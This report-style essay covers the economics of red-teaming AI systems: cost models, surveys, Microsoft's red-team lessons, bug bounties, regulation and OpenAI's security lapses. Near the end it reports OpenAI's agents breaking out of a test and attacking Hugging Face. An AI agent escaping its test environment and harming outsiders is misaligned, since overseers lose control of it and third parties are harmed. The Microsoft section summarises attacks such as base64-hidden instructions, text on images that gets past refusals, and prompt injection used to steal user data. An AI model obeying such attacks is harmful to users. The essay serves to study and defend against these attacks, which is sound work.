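A firm that can't estimate the probability of an attack can use the break-even rule to calculate how much a test and repairs would have to lower it to justify their price. With $4 million at stake, a test and repairs costing $60,000 have to lower the probability by 1.5 percentage points. If the firm is confident that the probability is below 1%, the work can't pay for itself. If the firm thinks the probability is between 5% and 20%, the work needs to remove only 30% of the risk at the low end of that range and 7.5% at the high end. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to agree on a single estimate of the probability.

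Expected loss also doesn't distinguish losses a company can survive from those it can't. A 2% chance of losing $4 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $800 million both have an expected loss of $80,000. A company worth $100 million could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one, so its owners might reasonably pay more to prevent the larger. Choi similarly notes that a risk-averse firm would estimate a higher cost of insecurity than an expected-loss model does.

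A purely financial calculation could lead the owners to the opposite conclusion. They can't lose more than the company's $100 million, so their own expected loss from the disaster is only $10,000. Customers, creditors and others would bear the rest of the loss.

### Attackers who adapt

The break-even rule treats the probability after testing as fixed, but attackers can study the new defences and adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, represents this with a defence that becomes less effective as the attacker invests in AI. The probability of a breach is

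*q* = *q₀h* ÷ (*q₀h* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 + *D*))

where *q₀* is the probability at the start, *h* is the strength of the attack and *D* the strength of the defence. The values of *h* and *D* in the table are invented.

| Situation | *h* | *D* | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side invests | 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| The firm improves its defence | 1 | 1 | 2.6% |
| The attacker learns to get round half of it | 1 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
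| The attacker's tools also become twice as strong | 2 | 0.5 | 6.6% |
| The same attacker faces no added defence | 2 | 0 | 9.5% |

The defence's benefit is the difference between the latest breach probability, 6.6%, and the 9.5% that the firm would face without it. If a breach costs $4 million, that difference of about three points is worth nearly $120,000 a year. A manager who instead compared the 6.6% with the 5.0% from before the investment would see a rise and might decide that the money was wasted.

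Gordon and Loeb's model has no attacker who responds in this way. Bono finds that adding one raises the best level of spending. A firm can narrow the attacker's advantage by running automated attacks on itself, but Bono argues that the firm can't remove it. An attacker can use a new flaw at once, whereas the firm has to fix it without breaking anything its customers rely on.

### Flaws that nobody repairs

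A red team's report makes a system safer only once someone acts on it. Cline knew about the flaw in its automated sorting of bug reports for more than five weeks before fixing it. If the company in the invented example fixes only enough flaws to get half the expected improvement, the probability falls to 4% instead of 3%, and the work is worth $40,000 instead of $80,000.

The type of repair can matter more than the number of tests. Majumdar and Chavan consider a system in which many attacks succeed but exploit only a few weaknesses. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks, split equally among 20 weaknesses, and each test tries one of the 1,000 at random. Testers need about 7,500 tests on average to find and fix everything if each repair blocks only the prompt they used, but about 72 if each repair removes the underlying weakness. A filter for one prompt may therefore cost much more overall,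 even if it is cheap to add.

These results depend on repairs working and continuing to work. Further training can undo them, and a new feature or a longer permitted conversation can make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks and running it again after every update. The collection should also include harmless requests, because a system that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The firm should include the cost of these repeated tests in the cost of the original repair.

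### Harm to outsiders

A firm normally counts only its own losses. Suppose the attack in the invented example would also cost customers and other companies $6 million, none of which the firm would have to pay. Lowering the attack's probability from 5% to 3% is then worth $200,000 to society but only $80,000 to the firm. The firm would turn down a $120,000 programme of tests and repairs that would benefit society as a whole. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this "rational underinvestment", because the firm is judging its own interests correctly.

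Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) extended the 37% limit to such harm in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They found that counting this harm raises the best spending for society by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. In the example, that loss is 5% × $6 million = $300,000, so the increase is at most about $110,000, which is more than the $73,600 limit on what the firm should spend for its own benefit.

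Harm to outsiders can also change which kind of defence is best. In Majumdar and Chavan's setting, deterrence became the best choice once the loss rose by half. If outsiders bore that extra loss, deterring the attacker would be best for society, but the firm would still prefer to accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that AI laboratories have a particular reason to underspend on security. If a foreign government planted a backdoor in a laboratory's model for use in a future war, the laboratory's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Competition makes the problem worse, because a laboratory that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

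One firm's security spending can also harm others. Bono argues that when attackers look for the easiest valuable target, some private defence merely sends them to another company. Firms may then spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks, which would help everyone. Bono has not proved this for a market with many defenders, but the argument suggests that subsidising shared intelligence might do more good than subsidising private defences.

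Nevo wants the US government to test strategically important AI systems itself. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly exercises using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and laboratories would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some methods that states use, so a laboratory could not buy an equivalent test.

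## What firms test and what they pay

Under the break-even rule, a firm would set its testing budget by the losses it expects to prevent, but incidents, customers and the law also influence what firms spend. Surveys suggest that more firms now check AI tools before using them, though these checks may be much less thorough than red-teaming. Published prices range from a few hundred dollars for a minor flaw to $200,000 for a full assessment.

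### What practitioners told researchers

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. All of the organisations said that AI security mattered to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on models. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were still the main threats and that attacks on models looked futuristic.

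Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, probably by mistake. Ten organisations bought machine learning as a service, and some respondents expected the provider to handle security.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and none chose the machine-learning supply chain or flaws in software packages. The researchers suspected that the fame of Microsoft's Tay chatbot had made poisoning seem more pressing. Attackers have since used malicious models and packages repeatedly, while confirmed cases of poisoning remain rare.

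These interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were headquartered in the United States or Europe. Twenty-two, including ten cybersecurity firms, worked in security-sensitive fields, so an average company was probably even less prepared.

A more recent but much smaller study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026), surveyed 12 professionals online. The researchers recruited some of them through a 2023 conference, so some answers may be several years old. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects they had worked on. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on models, but a machine-learning background made no clear difference.

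When Kakkad and colleagues asked about STRIDE, respondents considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical threats to models, and worried least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. That ranking would suit a classifier better than an assistant that can run commands, because an attacker who misdirects such an assistant gains its permissions.

The respondents rated ethics above convenience and money as an influence on whether firms adopt defences. This is weak evidence about budgets, because the respondents may not have controlled one and may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they put money before ethics. There were also only 12 respondents, so a single answer changes any percentage by about eight points.

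In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. The Forum adds that 40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them only once. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine. A "process" could be anything from a supplier questionnaire to a month of red-teaming, so the rise does not show how many organisations attack their own systems.

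An official British survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found much less activity. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures for it, according to a summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. That is about 7% of all businesses. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that a third had no plans to introduce any.

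The British survey includes very small businesses, and a firm that is only considering AI may have nothing to protect yet. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 24% and 64%.

### How Microsoft tested 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed account of Microsoft's practice. The company set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including models and applications built around models.

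**Choosing targets.** The team starts with the harm a failure could cause and works backwards to how an attacker might cause it. It narrows the choice by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. Larger models can often read instructions disguised in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. If a small model can't read base64, testing it with such instructions wastes time. The setting also matters, because a model that summarises patients' records can do more harm than the same model helping someone write a story.

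The team also tests for harm to users who are not hostile. In one operation, testers played people in distress, including some who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful answers are probably worse when given to ordinary users than when given to someone who has worked hard to obtain them.

**Automating attacks.** As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates variations of a hostile prompt, holds conversations with the target and scores the answers. PyRIT can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how likely a failure is.

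**Using people.** A model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team used specialists for those subjects. Testers also need to know the language and culture of a product's users. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over from English surprisingly well, but it did not assume this would hold for languages with less training data. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

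Researchers often use a model's internal calculations to work out the most damaging input, which takes a lot of computing power and usually requires white-box access. The red team found that basic methods often worked as well or better. For example, one model that accepts images usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when testers wrote the request on a picture.

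A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to request information from Microsoft's internal systems. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The attack would have worked on any video service running the same version, whether or not it contained a model.

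Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate these points with five case studies, including the FFmpeg fault, but don't count how many operations succeeded through simple attacks or ordinary faults. The cases are therefore good evidence that such weaknesses matter in real products, but not of how common the weaknesses are.

The most serious attacks often combined methods. In one operation, testers prompted an application in a less common language to learn the names of its internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to take private user data. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this attack, because it depended on what the surrounding software allowed the script to do.

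### What testing costs

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price of an outside test at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Forrester, a consultancy, sells advice on choosing vendors, so its range is a guide to asking prices. For the invented company that stands to lose $4 million, the $25,000 test would have to lower the annual probability of an attack by about 0.6 percentage points to pay for itself. The $200,000 assessment would have to eliminate the company's entire 5% annual risk, before counting the cost of any repairs.

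A company can instead offer a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who find and report a flaw. OpenAI has published its rates since 2023.

| Date | Type of reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Average paid soon after the launch | $1,287.50 |
| April 2023 | Highest on offer | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Highest on offer | $100,000 |
| November 2026 | Critical flaw in a main product, before bonuses | Up to $30,000 |
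| November 2026 | Exceptional flaw, with every bonus | Up to $171,925 |

The early figures come from Fortune (2023), which reported that most rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced the first large increase, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes the current scheme. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how the bonuses multiply. A flaw in a new feature adds 30% and a high-quality report 15%, and the published total implies another 15% for the most loyal researchers:

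$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI gave this total as an example and has not yet paid it, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is the $30,000 maximum plus the same three bonuses, so a newcomer would get less. Before the increase, the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, Punto Informatico reports.

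By March 2026 OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. If the average reward had stayed at $1,287.50, the total would be about $527,000 over almost three years, less than the cost of three full assessments at Forrester's highest price. The real total could be much higher, because the maximum reward rose fivefold in 2025.

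The company also has to pay staff to check each report. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving too many unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI's extra payment for a reproducible demonstration may help, because its engineers can more quickly confirm a flaw they can reproduce.

Automated tests can be cheap to run and expensive to interpret. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 hostile prompts to its model 50 times each, and the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 each time. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the prices assumed earlier for distillation, the computing costs are:

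- reading: 50 million tokens × $3 per million = $150
- writing: 25 million tokens × $15 per million = $375
- total: $525

If a scoring program flags 2% of the answers, someone has to check 1,000 of them. At five minutes each, this takes about 83 hours and costs $8,300 at $100 an hour, 16 times as much as the computing. Tests of agents cost more to run, because an agent may read many files and take dozens of steps in each attempt.

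An in-house team is a fixed cost. Three testers at $200,000 a year each would cost as much as three full assessments at Forrester's highest price, so a firm with one chatbot has little reason to employ them. Microsoft has more reason to, because outside firms would have charged between $2 million and $16 million for 80 operations at Forrester's prices.

### What each kind of testing can find

Price is only part of the choice, because the methods find different flaws.

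| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-off outside test | Faults the firm's own staff have overlooked | Faults introduced after the test |
| Continuous automated testing | Known attacks that start working again after an update; failures that happen only occasionally | New kinds of harm; attacks that need knowledge of the business |
| In-house team | Attacks that combine several parts of the system; flaws in unfinished designs | Assumptions the team shares with the engineers |
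| Bug bounty | Unusual flaws that only one outsider in thousands would notice | Anything outsiders can't reach or the rules exclude |

Repeating an attack matters because a model's answers vary randomly. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the model is safe, while one who tries it 150 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Forrester therefore recommends reporting each weakness as a probability, rather than as present or absent, as conventional penetration tests usually do.

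OpenAI's separate bounty for safety problems covers hostile text that takes control of an agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). An attack that works 10% of the time would earn nothing, although a criminal who tried it ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule saves OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it means the company needs automated tests to find the less reliable attacks.

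The methods work best together. If an in-house team adds each new attack it discovers to the automated tests, outside testers have more time to look for problems nobody has thought of.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have reduced red-teaming, once a broad exercise, to a search for bad answers from a finished model. This leaves out the software around the model, the people who use it and the possibility of a dishonest employee. They trace the practice to the war games of the nineteenth-century Prussian army and later to military units that challenged their own side's plans.

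Majumdar and colleagues want firms to keep testing models and to add a wider exercise covering seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. A week before launch is too late to ask, because the company has already spent the money. Majumdar works for a vendor, Vijil, and may have a commercial interest in broader testing, but the argument doesn't depend on who sells the service.

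An earlier critique, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), compares six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The companies did not disclose all their methods, so when a company says it has red-teamed a model, customers may not know whether the testers spent an afternoon typing prompts or several months attacking the whole service.

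Microsoft's testers agree with much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore databases, filters and other ordinary components will miss important flaws. Their own tests covered these components. They add that safety benchmarks use fixed questions and so can measure only harms already defined.

Forrester's more practical explanation for narrow tests is that firms often leave out infrastructure to save money. One interviewee pointed out that a firm would check the same controls in any other software. A firm that can afford only the $25,000 test might do better to have its ordinary security staff examine the servers and permissions, and to use the outside testers' time on the model.

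OpenAI's bounties do not fit the criticism very well either. The safety scheme excludes general jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The scheme pays up to $7,500, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, whereas a critical security flaw in ChatGPT can earn $30,000 before bonuses. The rewards are higher for conventional security flaws, but they are only a small part of the company's spending on tests, so they don't show how it divides the rest.

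The criticism is most convincing about what happens after a test. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" unless someone ranks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. At Microsoft the red team finds the risks and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This separation keeps the testers independent of the product teams, but someone must have the authority to delay a launch when the two disagree.

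### Customers, insurers and the law

A test can pay for itself without preventing any attack. Suppose a hospital will sign a $500,000 contract only if the seller of an AI system provides a safety report. A $25,000 test that produces the report is then worth buying even if the seller thinks an attack is impossible. Forrester recommends using customer demands like this to justify testing budgets. But the seller has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest report the hospital will accept, so the hospital should specify what the testers must attack and ask to see which flaws remain.

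Insurance can encourage or discourage testing. An insurer might refuse to cover an AI system that nobody has tested, or charge less for one that has passed a good test. But an insured firm also has less to lose. If a policy pays $3 million of a $4 million loss, reducing the annual probability of that loss from 5% to 3% saves the firm an average of only $20,000 a year, compared with $80,000 without insurance. The insurer gets the other $60,000, and the firm shares in it only if it negotiates a lower premium.

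Laws can require tests that a firm would not choose to buy. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must run and document adversarial tests as part of evaluating the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

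The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a provider can't comply by testing prompts alone. A company that only builds a help-desk assistant on someone else's model does not have these duties, even though its own software may contain the most dangerous flaw. It might wrongly assume that the provider's tests cover the assistant, much as some firms in the 2020 interviews relied on their suppliers.

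Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Their effect on red-teaming will depend on whether auditors attack the systems themselves or only check that a company has followed its own procedures. An annual audit also leaves long gaps for a company that changes its models every few months.

### Speed and security at OpenAI

Complaints from OpenAI's staff suggest that a company can hear about security weaknesses for years before it reassigns many people to fix them. Some employees raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 4 November. The Indian Express's version of the report says that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping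 up with Google and Anthropic.

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, shared a memo with some board members arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that competition was too intense for AI leaders to slow down for the sake of security.

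DT Next's copy of a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes a more specific warning. Two employees say they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet the release date, and the employees say no extra protection followed. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

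The newspaper saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than recollections alone. The executives may have judged that a delay would cost OpenAI more than the likely damage, but if so, they left out the harm to Hugging Face.

OpenAI rejects the suggestion that it neglects security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI takes all reports seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

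In August, following the July attack, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes an earlier effort in which OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. If these are the same effort, its cost depends heavily on which description is accurate. At a hypothetical firm with 400 engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, moving 100 of them to security for a month would cost $2.5 million full-time or $500,000 at one day a week, both far more than the highest bounty.

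On 2 November OpenAI announced another security sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. Cathedral had said days earlier that it had broken into Anthropic. OpenAI announced the sprint on the same day as the higher bounties, about a month after staff found the hidden recorder and after Reuters had asked the company about the complaints. Employees had warned about security for about four years, but the largest known commitments of staff and money came within four months of a public attack. The timing does not prove that the recorder or the press caused the new spending, since a large company may plan such work for months.
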